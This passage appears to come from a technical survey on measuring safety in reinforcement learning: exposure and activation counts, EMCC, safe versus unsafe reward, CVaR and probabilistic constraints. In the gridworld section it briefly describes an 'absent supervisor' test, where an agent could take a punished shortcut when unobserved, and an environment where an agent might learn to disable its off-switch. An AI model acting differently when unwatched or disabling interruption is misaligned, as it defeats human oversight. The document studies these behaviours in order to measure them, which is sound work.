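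The length of training affects published failure ratios. Hsu and colleagues report cumulative failures during learning relative to the worst method on each task. In a navigation task with static hazards, PPO, a standard learning algorithm, scores 1.00, and their best variant, which adds a memory of successful recovery actions and an adaptive penalty, scores 0.29. Longer training would bring these scores closer together unless PPO kept failing at more than about 3.4 times the other agent's rate.

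### Failures caused by exploration

Some failures during training come from actions that the policy would not have chosen. In ε-greedy exploration, a common method, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. Four-Room has four moves and uses ε = 0.12, so if random moves are equally likely, an agent walking beside a trap has a 3% chance (0.12 / 4) per step of stepping into it by accident.

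Each of the 128 Four-Room tasks lasts 20,000 steps. If an agent with a perfect policy spent a tenth of those steps next to a trap, it would have about 60 accidental exposures per task, or about 7,680 over the whole sequence. If traps fire 5% of the time, about 384 of those exposures would activate one.

Feng and colleagues tested how much exploration adds to the failure count of SFT-CoP, their method for transferring a constrained policy to new tasks. The results in their paper come from training with random exploration, but in one supplementary run they set ε to zero after task 64. SFT-CoP's failure curve then became almost flat, whereas its failures kept rising when exploration was left on. These failures are exposures, since a step in a trap always incurred a cost. Nearly all of SFT-CoP's later failures therefore came from random actions and their consequences, so its curve under normal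 training makes the policy look more dangerous than it was.

The agent went on learning in tasks 65 to 128, so the experiment doesn't test a frozen policy. The agent also had an advantage that many would lack, because Four-Room's traps stay in the same cells from task to task and it had 64 tasks in which to learn where they were. An agent that never explored might fail to find the traps or the rewards. A fair comparison also requires switching exploration off for every method, as Feng and colleagues did, because an agent that walks through traps deliberately will still do so without random actions.

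Switching off randomness during testing can misrepresent a policy that is itself random. The best policy for a budget of 0.02 activations per episode takes the trap route in 40% of episodes. If the tester always picks the more likely action, the agent takes the side passage every time and its average reward falls from 9.4 to 9. With a budget of 0.03, the best policy takes the trap route in 60% of episodes. Under the same test, the agent would take that route every time and average 0.05 activations per episode, so a policy that meets its budget would appear to break it. The test should pick actions by the same rule the agent will use in deployment.

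### Training harm and the finished policy

Ray and colleagues expect more agents to learn directly in the real world, where failures during training do damage. When an agent learns only in simulation, those failures waste little more than computing time, so the finished policy is what matters. An evaluation that counts failures both during and after training is useful in either case.

Failure counts during training and after it can differ widely. In *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measure cumulative violation, the average amount by which a policy's cost exceeds the budget over training. On a task that limits a humanoid robot's speed, all four methods they compared finished within the budget, but three had exceeded it during training. PPOLag and PPOPID, which both adjust a penalty automatically, differed little at the end of training, but PPOPID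 had exceeded the budget by less on every task where either exceeded it. P3O learned faster than both on five of eight tasks, but had the highest cumulative violation of the four methods on all tasks but one.

Tomilin and colleagues define cumulative violation using the policy's cost when evaluated at successive points in training, so it can miss costs that the agent incurs only while exploring. The hazards in these tasks add cost on every contact or in proportion to depth, so a low figure reflects avoidance rather than traps that happened not to fire.

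*CSPO* measures violation frequency, the share of training epochs (blocks of training between policy updates) in which the average episode cost exceeds the limit. The measure excludes the first 30% of training, so an agent that exceeds the limit throughout that period but not afterward scores zero, the same as an agent that never exceeds it. *CSPO* also measures time to safety, the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost returns within the limit.

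Both measures need careful interpretation when costs are random. Suppose an epoch contains 100 episodes in the corridor, each activation has a cost of 1, and the limit is an average cost of 0.02 per episode. A policy that takes the trap route in 40% of its episodes has an expected cost exactly at the limit, but by chance it will exceed the limit, with three or more activations, in 32% of epochs. An agent that always takes the trap route will exceed it in 88%. Violation frequency still distinguishes the two, but a policy that satisfies the constraint would appear to violate it in about a third of epochs.

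Other papers apply a stricter standard to training. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require every policy the agent uses while learning to keep its expected cost within the budget, and they report the maximum violation over training. Their method met this requirement at every iteration in two simulated balancing tasks, but a version that checked the constraint against only its average prediction of how the system would move did not.

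*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) reports violations during and after training separately in its results table. On a simulated Mars terrain, the comparison method had one violation while exploring and none afterward, while using what it had learned. The new method had none in either phase. Totals alone would not have shown whether the comparison method's violation occurred under its finished policy.

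*SafeExplorer* measures "falls-to-success", the number of falls before the agent's average reward crosses a chosen threshold and stays above it. An agent therefore can't score well by doing nothing. Runs that never reach the threshold stay in the results as unsolved, so a method can't look safe because its worst runs were left out. During training, a recovery mechanism steps in when the agent is in danger. The final evaluation freezes the policy and switches this mechanism off to test whether the agent has learned to stay upright by itself.

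Failure counts also depend on what happened before counting began. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), agents explored with the help of a safety policy trained beforehand. They made no mistakes over three runs with one such policy, and more than 25 with the worst. If the earlier training also causes harm, leaving it out understates the total harm from learning.

### Long stays and brief contacts

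The total number of exposures doesn't show whether they came one at a time or in a long block. For a robot in a hot area, ten seconds without a break may be much worse than ten visits of one second each. The expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), proposed in 2024 to measure safety during training, is the length of the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost in each episode, averaged over episodes. In the five-episode log, the longest runs of exposures are 1, 20, 1, 10 and 0 steps, so the EMCC is 6.4.

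The measure works well when every exposure has a cost. An agent that stays in a hazard for ten steps scores 10, and one that makes ten separate one-step visits scores 1, although their totals are equal. Random activations largely remove this difference if only they carry a cost:

| Activation probability | Total activations, either agent | EMCC, one ten-step stay | EMCC, ten one-step visits |
|---|---|---|---|
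| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

With p = 0.05, two activations in a row are rare even during a long stay, so the longest run is usually 0 or 1. If an activation ends the episode, the longest run cannot exceed 1, and EMCC becomes the share of episodes with an activation. Calculating EMCC from exposures instead of activations restores the scores of 10 and 1, whatever the activation probability.

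Even then, EMCC can't replace the total. An episode with five separate ten-step stays in unsafe states scores the same as one with a single ten-step stay. Leaving briefly halfway through a long stay can halve the score, so an agent trained to minimise EMCC could learn to leave and re-enter unsafe states repeatedly.

### What to report

The basic training record is the cumulative number of exposures and activations at regular intervals, with the steps, episodes and reward up to the same points. Readers can then calculate the slope of the curve and any of the rates. The report should state the exploration setting and when it changed, whether an activation ends the episode, and whether the count includes pretraining. If long stays matter, it should also include EMCC calculated from exposures.

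To test the finished policy, the evaluator stops all learning and runs new episodes with the action rule and safety mechanisms that the agent will use in deployment. If those include a recovery mechanism, a second test without it shows how much the policy depends on it. The results should include exposures and activations per episode, the share of episodes with at least one activation, and the average cost alongside the budget.

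Counting exposures matters most in this second test because the test is usually short. Tomilin and colleagues average over 128 evaluation episodes. In the corridor, an agent that walked through the trap in every episode would produce 128 exposures but only about six activations, and chance could easily halve or double the number of activations.

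## Separating safe reward from unsafe reward

Exposure counts measure how much risk an agent takes, but they don't show what it gains by taking it. An agent that strays into a trap by accident can have the same count as one that goes there to collect a reward. Feng and colleagues distinguish the two cases by dividing the total reward R into two parts,

$$R_{\text{unsafe}} = \sum_t r_t\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the source of } r_t \text{ is unsafe}], \qquad R_{\text{safe}} = R - R_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

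In Four-Room, reward comes from objects. The unsafe objects are in the bottom-left and top-right rooms, where an agent has to risk the traps to collect them. In Reacher, reward comes from regions, so whether it is labelled safe or unsafe depends on where the tip of the arm is at each step.

Feng and colleagues plot both parts as a running total over all tasks and as the amount collected in each task. The running total shows how much of an agent's reward came from hazards overall. The per-task plot shows whether that amount is rising or falling. In Four-Room, each point averages eight tasks, which smooths out some of the variation in object values.

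### The room with two buttons

For a harder test, Feng and colleagues built a custom Safety Gym room. A robot starts in one corner, at (−0.5, −0.5), and must reach a goal in the opposite corner, at (0.5, 0.5). A "safe button" is in the open at (−0.5, 0.5), and a "risky button" is inside a trap at (0.5, −0.5). A second trap is in the centre of the room. The robot earns reward only by touching a button or the goal, and incurs a cost of 1 when it enters a trap. It trains on four tasks in turn, for 200,000 steps each. Only the button rewards change between tasks.

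| Task | Safe button | Risky button | Risky button minus entry cost | Better single button after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | risky |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | safe |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | risky |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | safe |

In every task, a safe agent should touch the safe button, continue to the goal and leave the risky button alone. Feng and colleagues set the cost limit close to zero, so an agent that respects it cannot regularly visit the trap.

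The tasks differ in how much incentive they give an agent to touch the risky button. Tasks 1 and 3 are the strongest tests of caution, because the risky button is worth more than the safe one even after the cost is subtracted. In task 2, an agent that subtracts the cost from its reward gains nothing from the risky button, so staying away is weak evidence of caution. In task 4, an agent that touches only the safe button and one that touches only the risky button both earn a total reward of 3. Splitting the total into safe and unsafe reward distinguishes them, because the first agent's reward is all safe and the second's is all unsafe.

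Failures alone wouldn't show which button the robot touched either. The central trap lies on the straight line from the start to the goal and on the line between the two buttons, so the robot can fail by taking a short cut as well as by visiting the risky button. For this room, Feng and colleagues published failures and total reward but not the split between safe and unsafe reward, so either explanation remains possible.

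### When the trap seldom fires

Each entry into a trap in the button room incurs a cost of 1. Suppose instead that the traps fired on 5% of exposures and incurred a cost of 20 each time they fired, which would keep the average cost per exposure at 1. In task 1, one agent touches only the risky button, with one exposure per episode, and another touches only the safe button.

The first agent has a 36% chance of completing 20 episodes without a failure, the same as for twenty crossings of the corridor trap. In that case, neither agent would have a recorded failure. Separating safe from unsafe reward distinguishes the agents after a single episode, when the first has an unsafe reward of 4 and the second has 0. After 20 episodes, the unsafe rewards are 80 and 0.

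An exposure count would separate these agents just as early, but it isn't always available. Four-Room, for example, signals a failure but not a harmless exposure. The evaluator can still reconstruct the unsafe reward from a log of the objects collected. Where exposures are recorded, separating the rewards also helps explain them. Many exposures with little unsafe reward suggest accidents or shortcuts, while a steady unsafe reward suggests that the agent has learned to enter the hazardous area.

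However, unsafe reward doesn't measure the size of the risk. A robot that spends ten steps in the trap to reach the button earns the same reward of 4 as one that spends a single step there, but its chance of at least one activation is 40% instead of 5%. The results should include both exposures and unsafe reward.

Unsafe reward can also change because the task changes. An agent that touches the risky button once per episode throughout training earns unsafe rewards of 4, 1, 5 and 3 in the four tasks. The drop from 4 to 1 could look like learning, although the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Dividing by the unsafe reward available in each task gives 100% for all four.

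### Labelling the reward

The evaluator labels every object and region before training starts, because labels chosen afterwards can favour one method. During training and testing, the evaluator logs each reward with its label, the agent's position and the number of exposures since the previous reward.

Penalties from activations need a separate column, because subtracting them from unsafe reward would make that measure depend on luck again. In the example above, an agent that touches the risky button in all 20 episodes would have an unsafe reward of 80 with no activations, 60 with one and 0 with four. Someone who saw only the 0 might conclude that the agent had avoided the trap.

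Labelling reward as safe or unsafe by its location ignores any hazard the agent crosses to reach it. In the two-route corridor, the goal lies outside the trap, so an agent that takes the trap route gets a safe reward of 10 and an unsafe reward of 0. An agent that takes the side passage gets 9 and 0, so it looks worse and no safer.

A third label, crossing reward, solves this by covering reward earned outside a hazard when the agent has had an exposure since its previous reward. An agent that takes the trap route then earns 10 in crossing reward and no safe reward. The evaluator has to decide how to treat exposures on the way out of a hazard, since a robot that touches the risky button must leave the trap before it can reach the goal. One option is to ignore them if the agent has just collected unsafe reward in that hazard.

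The crossing label suits tasks with occasional rewards. If the agent receives a reward at every step, the label lasts only one step after the agent leaves the hazard. Extending the label to the end of the episode causes the opposite error, because one accidental exposure at the start would mark all later rewards as unsafe. When rewards come at every step, exposures are the better record of crossings.

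**Reward that varies with distance.** Reacher's reward is 1 − 4δ per step, where δ is the distance to the target. Over a 500-step episode, an arm waiting at the edge of a hazard around the target earns about 380, all of it safe. An arm resting on the target earns 500 before penalties, all of it unsafe. The unsafe total overstates the gain from entering the hazard, which is only about 120, because the arm could have earned the other 380 by waiting outside.

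Reward also changes from safe to unsafe at the hazard's edge, even though the amount earned per step barely changes there. An arm that spends half the episode just inside the hazard, 0.059 from the target, earns an unsafe reward of about 191 over those 250 steps, but this is only about 1 more than it would have earned by waiting at the edge. Reporting the extra reward from being inside, alongside the number of exposures, avoids exaggerating the gain from entering the hazard. The exposures still matter because 250 of them produce 8.75 activations on average at Reacher's activation probability of 0.035.

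Some of Reacher's hazards overlap, so the label has to cover every hazard and not just the one around the current target. For example, an arm that hovers at (0.16, 0) while waiting for the target at (0.22, 0) is at the edge of that target's circle but well inside the circle centred on (0.14, 0).

Unsafe reward can be negative in Reacher, because the reward is negative when the arm is more than 0.25 from the target. Suppose the target is at (0.14, 0) and a badly trained arm rests at (−0.14, 0), the centre of another hazard. The arm earns −0.12 per step, for an unsafe reward of −60 over the episode, and averages 17.5 activations. An arm that never enters a hazard has an unsafe reward of 0, so a reader who takes lower unsafe reward to mean safer behaviour would rank the badly trained arm as safer.

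Gains and losses can also cancel out. A Four-Room agent that collects one unsafe object worth 0.8 and another worth −0.8 has an unsafe reward of 0, the same as an agent that collects neither. This problem arises in published results. When Feng and colleagues compared their method with two that learn each task from scratch, the plotted unsafe reward per task in Four-Room fell below zero. Plotting gains and losses separately, along with the number of unsafe objects collected, would show whether such a figure comes from caution or bad choices.

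A map of where the agent goes doesn't depend on the sign of the reward. Gimelfarb and colleagues tested trained Four-Room agents on 27 new tasks and counted visits to each cell over 100 episodes. Each task assigned a different combination of the values −1, 0 and 1 to the three object classes. The risk-averse agent almost always avoided the objects in the dangerous rooms, but the risk-neutral agent did not reliably avoid them. The difference was clearest in tasks where particular classes of object were valuable.

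### Agents that are safe because they do nothing

An agent that never leaves its starting cell has no exposures, no failures and no unsafe reward, so these measures do not penalize inactivity. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave each of their small grid environments a performance function, a second reward function that the agent never observes. It scores both how well the agent achieves its objective and how safely. An agent that reaches the goal safely scores higher than one that reaches it unsafely, but one that does nothing may score lower than either.

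Their "absent supervisor" environment shows how the scoring works. The agent loses 1 per step and earns 50 at the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. A short path crosses a tile that carries a punishment of 30, but the agent receives the punishment only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. The performance function deducts the 30 on every visit, whether or not the supervisor is there. If the short path takes 8 steps and a longer, permitted path takes 16, the scores are:

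| Behaviour | Visible reward, supervisor absent | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Short path over the tile | 42 | 12 |
| Long path | 34 | 34 |
| Staying put | −100 | −100 |

The same rule can remove luck from the score for a random trap by deducting a fixed amount for every exposure, whether or not the trap fires. In the corridor, a deduction of 0.5 equals the average penalty and gives the trap route 9.5 in every episode. The evaluator still has to decide whether the average penalty is the right deduction. If the deduction is between 1 and 10, the side passage scores best, followed by the trap route and then standing still. If it is above 10, standing still beats the trap route. A performance function therefore includes a judgement about how much harm is worse than not finishing the task.

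The split avoids that judgement by keeping the two quantities separate. The agent that stands still has no safe reward, whereas the one in the side passage has 9. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of planning and scheduling problems for safe reinforcement learning, similarly counts an environment as solved to "reasonable optimality" only if an algorithm's average reward is within 35% of the optimum and its constraint violation is below 25. The reward requirement excludes an agent that stays safe by achieving nothing.

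For this test, the optimum has to be the most reward a safe agent can earn. In task 1 of the button room, an agent that touched both buttons once would earn 5, not counting the goal, while a perfectly safe agent would earn 1. If the optimum were set at 5, the perfectly safe agent would score 20% and fail a 35% rule. It scores 100% when the optimum is the best possible safe reward.

Less extreme cases are harder to notice. Feng and colleagues tested a version of their SFT-CoP method that carried over what it had learned from the previous task but didn't choose among the policies from all earlier tasks. It had a similar level of failures to the full method, so the two would have looked about equally good on failures alone. But it collected less reward and didn't improve in later tasks. They suggest that its policy didn't explore enough of the environment.

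### Reward per failure

Researchers have proposed several scores that combine reward and violations into one number, which makes agents easier to rank. *SafeOR-Gym* warns that these scores can hide the trade-off between the two. When hazards are random, an agent can also get a high combined score by luck.

In Reacher, Gimelfarb and colleagues' risk-averse method failed slightly more often than a rival but collected much more reward, so they divided return by failures. They first normalised the return so that 0 was a standard agent's average performance before training on the task and 1 was its performance afterwards. They then averaged the normalised return over the test tasks and divided it by the total number of failures. They describe the result as an estimate of the reward collected between failures.

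That interpretation works when failures are plentiful. It breaks down when there are few, as in the 20-episode test of the agent that touches the risky button for a reward of 4. The agent's total reward before penalties is always 80, but its score depends on how often the trap happens to fire:

| Failures | Chance | Reward per failure | Reward divided by failures plus one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | undefined | 80 |
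| 1 | 37.7% | 80 | 40 |
| 2 | 18.9% | 40 | 26.7 |
| 3 or more | 7.5% | 26.7 or less | 20 or less |

The agent that touches only the safe button earns a reward of 20 with no failures, so its reward per failure is undefined in every test. Adding one to the failure count makes the score computable and gives this agent 20. The risky agent then scores higher in 92% of tests. The risky agent earns more per episode even after average penalties, so the score is not wrong as a measure of efficiency, but it doesn't show that the other agent took no risk.

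If we divide by expected failures instead, luck no longer affects the risky agent's score, which becomes 80 in every test. The safe agent's score is still undefined.

When returns are negative, the more dangerous agent can also get the higher score. If two agents both have a normalised return of −0.2, the one with 10 failures scores −0.02 and the one with 100 failures scores −0.002.

In Reacher, Gimelfarb and colleagues found the clearest advantage for their method at the highest levels of risk aversion they tested, where failures were fewest and the ratio is most sensitive to chance. But at the highest level, the two methods had about the same number of failures, so the higher ratio there reflects a higher return. Reporting the return and the failures side by side would have supported the same conclusion.

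### Return from episodes within the budget

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports feasible return, the average return over only those episodes whose cost stayed within the limit. It also reports tail feasibility, the share of episodes within the limit during the last 20% of training.

It is essential to report the share of episodes within the limit alongside feasible return, because feasible return alone can rank first a method that usually breaks the limit. On PointGoal1, a Safety Gymnasium navigation task, a standard constrained method called CPO had the highest feasible return of the five methods, 19.21, but stayed within the limit in only 25.8% of its episodes. SteinGate had a feasible return of 9.77 and stayed within the limit in 98.7% of its episodes.

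When activation is random, feasible return has a further flaw. Suppose the corridor's budget is zero activations per episode. Every trap-route episode that stays within the budget is one in which the trap didn't fire, so its return is exactly 10:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{no activation}] = 10 \quad \text{for any } p < 1 \text{ and any penalty } c.$$

The side passage always returns 9. The trap route therefore has the higher feasible return however often the trap fires and however much harm it does. With the usual penalty of 10, the figures are:

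| Activation probability | Trap-route episodes within budget | Average return, trap route | Feasible return, trap route | Feasible return, side passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 9.5 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1 | 10 | 9 |

The agent behaves the same way in every episode, but the measure keeps only the episodes in which it was lucky. If the budget instead allows no exposures, no trap-route episode qualifies, and the evaluator can see that the agent has no safe episodes to average.

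Leaving out episodes can make sense when the reason isn't a harm. In another environment by Leike and colleagues, an operator's interruption has a 50% chance of stopping the agent on its way to the goal. The performance function scores only the episodes without an interruption, so that the agent isn't rewarded for disabling the off-switch. Leike and colleagues still warn that training an agent on this rule could introduce a bias.

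*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) accounts for every episode with a safe goal count, which adds up the goals an agent reaches while its cost stays within the budget. An over-budget episode adds nothing to the count but still takes up training time. The paper also notes that the count stays comparable when the environment changes and a longer safe path alters the reward.

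In the corridor, with a budget of zero activations, the trap route averages 95 safe goals per 100 episodes and the side passage 100. The order is now correct, but chance could hide the small gap in a short test, since the trap route has a 36% chance of 20 safe goals in 20 episodes. If exposures count against the budget instead, the scores are 0 and 100. Either way, an episode slightly over budget scores the same as one in which the robot is destroyed. The paper presents this insensitivity to extreme outliers as an advantage, but an evaluator concerned with rare, severe harm needs to see those outliers.

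## Measuring rare and severe outcomes

An average can hide a rare large loss. The trap route in the two-route corridor averages 9.5 whether the trap fires 50% of the time with a penalty of 1, 5% with a penalty of 10, or 1% with a penalty of 50.

### Median, variance and CVaR

The median is the middle return when the episodes are sorted. The variance is the average squared distance of the returns from their mean. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst fraction α of returns:

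$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[R] = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Here F⁻¹(τ) is the return below which the worst fraction τ of episodes fall. With α = 0.1, the formula averages the worst 10% of returns, and with α = 1 it gives the ordinary mean.

| Route | Mean | Median | Variance | CVaR, worst 10% | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side passage | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Trap, p = 0.5, c = 1 | 9.5 | 9 to 10 | 0.25 | 9 | 9 |
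| Trap, p = 0.05, c = 10 | 9.5 | 10 | 4.75 | 5 | 0 |
| Trap, p = 0.01, c = 50 | 9.5 | 10 | 24.75 | 5 | −40 |

The median doesn't reveal the two rarer traps, because more than half of the crossings are harmless. CVaR over the worst 10% of episodes reveals both but gives each the same score of 5. With the 5% trap, half of those worst episodes score 0 and half score 10. With the 1% trap, a tenth of them score −40 and the rest score 10. When the trap's probability p is at most the CVaR fraction α, the CVaR of a single crossing with penalty c is 10 − cp/α. For a given α, it therefore depends only on the product of probability and penalty, as the mean does. An evaluator who cares about an event with a 1% chance therefore needs α near 1%, which is a single episode in a test of 100.

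To compute CVaR from a list of episode returns:

1. Choose α and the number of episodes N before the test.
2. Run N episodes with the frozen policy and record each return, penalties included.
3. Sort the returns from lowest to highest.
4. Average the lowest αN of them.

If αN is not a whole number, the next-lowest return gets a partial weight. With 25 episodes and α = 0.1, αN is 2.5, so the evaluator adds the two lowest returns and half of the third-lowest, then divides by 2.5. For costs, where high values are bad, the evaluator uses the highest values instead.

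When there are several trained agents, averaging their separate CVaRs and computing one CVaR from their pooled episodes can give different results. Suppose one of five agents returns −50 in 20 of its 100 test episodes and −5 in the rest, while the other four always return −5. The CVaR over the worst 10% of episodes is −50 for the first agent and −5 for each of the others, which average −14. Pooling all 500 episodes and averaging the worst 50 gives −23, because the first agent's 20 episodes at −50 are all among those 50. The average of separate CVaRs describes a typical training run, while the pooled CVaR describes the risk to a user who might receive any of the five agents.

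### Risky PointMass

Ma and colleagues reported the mean, median and CVaR for Risky PointMass, in which a moving point loses 50 on 10% of the steps it spends inside a circle. They first trained an agent called DSAC to maximise average return, then trained the other agents only on its recorded experience. These included two versions of CODAC, the method they proposed. CODAC-N maximises average return, and CODAC-C maximises CVaR over the worst 10%.

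Each test had 100 episodes. The figures for the agents trained on recorded data are averages over five random seeds. The paper's "violations" are time steps inside the circle, so they are exposures.

| Agent | Trained to maximise | Mean | Median | CVaR, worst 10% | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSAC | average return | −7.69 | −3.82 | −49.9 | 94 |
| CODAC-N | average return | −8.60 | −4.05 | −51.96 | 108.3 |
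| CQL | average return | −7.51 | −4.18 | −43.44 | 93.4 |
| CODAC-CPW | return under human-like probability weights | −8.34 | −4.00 | −54.18 | 103.0 |
| ORAAC | CVaR, while imitating the data | −10.67 | −4.55 | −64.12 | 138.7 |
| CODAC-Wang | return with extra weight on bad outcomes | −6.01 | −4.46 | −16.80 | 7.0 |
| CODAC-C | CVaR | −6.05 | −4.89 | −14.73 | 0 |

A ranking by median would put CODAC-C last of the seven, although it is the only agent that never entered the circle.

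In the DSAC row, 94 exposures at p = 0.1 should produce about 9.4 penalties of 50 each, or 470 in total. Losses over the 100 episodes came to 769, with 499 in the worst ten episodes and 270 in the other ninety, or 3 per episode. Nine penalties in the worst ten, plus travel losses of about 5 per episode, would account for the 499.

All the penalties must fall in the worst ten episodes if the row describes a single test, as its lack of a standard deviation suggests. Every step has a negative reward, so an episode with a penalty returns less than −50. If such an episode ranked eleventh from the bottom, the ten below it would also return less than −50, and their average could not be −49.9. The median would barely change if each penalty were 5,000 instead of 50.

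CODAC-N is the fairest comparison for CODAC-C, since both learned from the same data by the same method. CODAC-N's 108.3 exposures imply an average penalty of about 5.4 per episode, so the remaining 3.2 of its loss came from travel. CODAC-C lost 6.05 per episode, all of it from travel. Going around the circle therefore increased the travel loss by about 2.9 per episode and avoided about 5.4 in penalties.

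The tail needs to be measured even when an agent is trained with a risk-averse objective. ORAAC was trained to optimise CVaR but had the worst CVaR in the table. Ma and colleagues attribute this to ORAAC imitating the recorded behaviour, which came from a risk-neutral agent and included many poor episodes from early in that agent's training.

A low CVaR does not always indicate danger either. CODAC-C's worst ten episodes averaged −14.73 without a single exposure. An efficient detour from the farthest starting corner reduces the return by only 8 or 9, so these episodes were slow or roundabout. Computing CVaR on the penalties alone separates exposure from inefficiency. CODAC-C then scores 0, while DSAC, with nine penalties in its worst ten episodes, scores −45.

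### Where CVaR and exposures disagree

In Risky Ant, the four-legged version of the task, the cautious agent, CODAC-C, had a lower mean return than CODAC-N (−456.0 against −432.7) but a better CVaR (−686.6 against −847.1). The CVaR gap of 160 is weak evidence by itself, because the standard deviations between seeds were 150 for CODAC-C and 309 for CODAC-N. The difference in exposures is stronger evidence. CODAC-C had 348 and CODAC-N had 936, with standard deviations of 70 and 186.

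Ma and colleagues also tested simulated runners and walkers that risked random penalties for high speed or a tilted body. CODAC-C had the better CVaR on only about half of the datasets. On one walking dataset it scored 902 against 1,159 for CODAC-N, even though CODAC-C was trained to improve the worst outcomes. Ma and colleagues suggest that CVaR estimates are noisier than averages and can make training unstable. The test results are also noisy because each test used ten episodes, so the worst 10% was a single episode.

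On another walking dataset, CODAC-C had a better CVaR than CODAC-N (261 against 106), but one trained CODAC-C agent spent 15% of its steps beyond the safe angle, compared with 9% for one CODAC-N agent. This difference may be chance, since it comes from only one agent of each kind and ten episodes. However, an agent can have a better CVaR and still spend more time beyond the safe angle, because walking well can earn enough reward to offset the penalties even in a bad episode.

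### Expected cost and the chance of any failure

CVaR describes the size of bad outcomes. A designer may instead want to limit failures directly, either by capping their expected number per episode or by capping the probability that an episode contains any. If K is the number of failures in an episode, the two quantities satisfy

$$P(K \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[K],$$

because every episode with a failure adds at least 1 to the total. They are equal when K never exceeds 1.

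In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) define cost so that its expected total equals the probability of failure. In their setting, an agent that enters an unsafe state can never return to safety, as when a walking robot falls over. They assign a cost of 1 on entry and nothing afterwards. If every step after the fall also had a cost, the expected total would no longer equal the probability of failure.

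The two limits come apart once an episode can contain several failures. Here an agent spends ten steps in a trap with p = 0.05, or leaves earlier if a failure ends the episode:

| How the trap behaves | Expected failures | Chance of any failure |
|---|---|---|
| First failure ends the episode | 0.40 | 40% |
| Episode continues, exposures independent | 0.50 | 40% |
| Episode continues, trap always fires in 5% of episodes and never in the rest | 0.50 | 5% |

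Only the first case would meet a limit of 0.45 expected failures, and only the last would meet a 10% limit on the chance of any failure.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that a limit on expected cost can permit violations in every episode. For example, an agent that takes 20 unsafe steps in every episode meets a limit of 25, even though it never completes an episode safely. They consider such a limit unsuitable for a self-driving car, where even one collision is too many.

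A cost limit that keeps the expected number of unsafe steps per episode below δ also keeps the probability of any unsafe step below δ. With 200-step episodes and δ = 0.05, meeting this limit requires an average of fewer than 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, so more than 99.975% of steps must be safe.

The reverse does not hold. A policy that fails in 2% of episodes and spends ten unsafe steps in each failed episode meets the 5% probability limit, but it averages 0.2 unsafe steps per episode, four times the cost limit.

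Chen and colleagues bound how much return this extra strictness can sacrifice. If V_prob is the best return under the probability limit and V_cost the best under the corresponding cost limit, then

$$V_{\text{cost}} \le V_{\text{prob}} \le V_{\text{cost}} + \lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

where T + 1 is the number of steps and λ is the optimal penalty multiplier for the cost limit. A large λ means that the limit is hard to meet, and the possible sacrifice is then larger. At δ = 0 the two limits coincide, since an expected count of zero and a zero chance of failure are the same requirement. The proof assumes that the agent can represent any policy.

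Both limits apply to states. An agent that crosses the corridor trap once per episode exceeds a 5% limit on exposure but just meets a 5% limit on failure. The limit can be applied to activations only if the state records whether one has occurred.

**Discounting weakens the guarantee.** Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to discounted costs. A discounted sum gives little weight to failures late in an episode, so a policy can meet the cost limit while failing more often than δ. They show that the chance of failure is at most δκ, with

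$$\kappa = \frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{(T+1)(1-\gamma)\gamma^T}.$$

Discounting multiplies the probability bound by κ. Without discounting, κ is 1 and the original guarantee holds. The paper's humanoid robot makes 50 decisions per second for 10 seconds, or 500 steps. Over 500 steps with δ = 0.05, a discount factor of 0.999 raises the bound from 5% to 6.5%, and a factor of 0.99 raises it to 150%, which guarantees nothing. Dividing the allowed cost by κ restores the 5% bound but makes the constraint more conservative.

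Mestres and colleagues nonetheless trained their robots with the discounted cost limit, because learning tended to stall under the probability limit. They suspect the probability limit's signal is too sparse, because it records only whether the whole episode was safe, while a cost marks each unsafe step. For evaluation, they reported the share of episodes with at least one violation. Training on one quantity and testing the other is sensible here, particularly since they acknowledge that their experiments do not meet some assumptions of their theory.

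### How often and how far over the limit

Some evaluations start from a cost budget and ask how badly the agent breaks it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, define two measures for training. The violation rate is the share of episodes whose total cost exceeds the limit d. The violation magnitude is the average excess over the episodes that break the limit:

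$$\text{magnitude} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{viol}}}\sum_{i\,:\,C_i>d}(C_i-d).$$

Here C_i is the cost of episode i and N_viol is the number of episodes over the limit.

The violation rate doesn't measure severity. With a cost limit of 25, an episode with a cost of 26 counts the same as one with a cost of 500, and an episode with a cost of 24 doesn't count as a violation. The magnitude doesn't measure how often violations occur, and it can rise when an agent becomes safer. Suppose that ten episodes out of 100 exceed the limit, nine by 1 and one by 91. The magnitude is the average excess across those ten episodes, which is 10. If further training removes the nine small violations, the rate falls from 10% to 1%, but the magnitude rises to 91.

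Averaging the excess over all episodes, counting episodes within the limit as zero, avoids this reversal. In the example, this average falls from 1.00 to 0.91.

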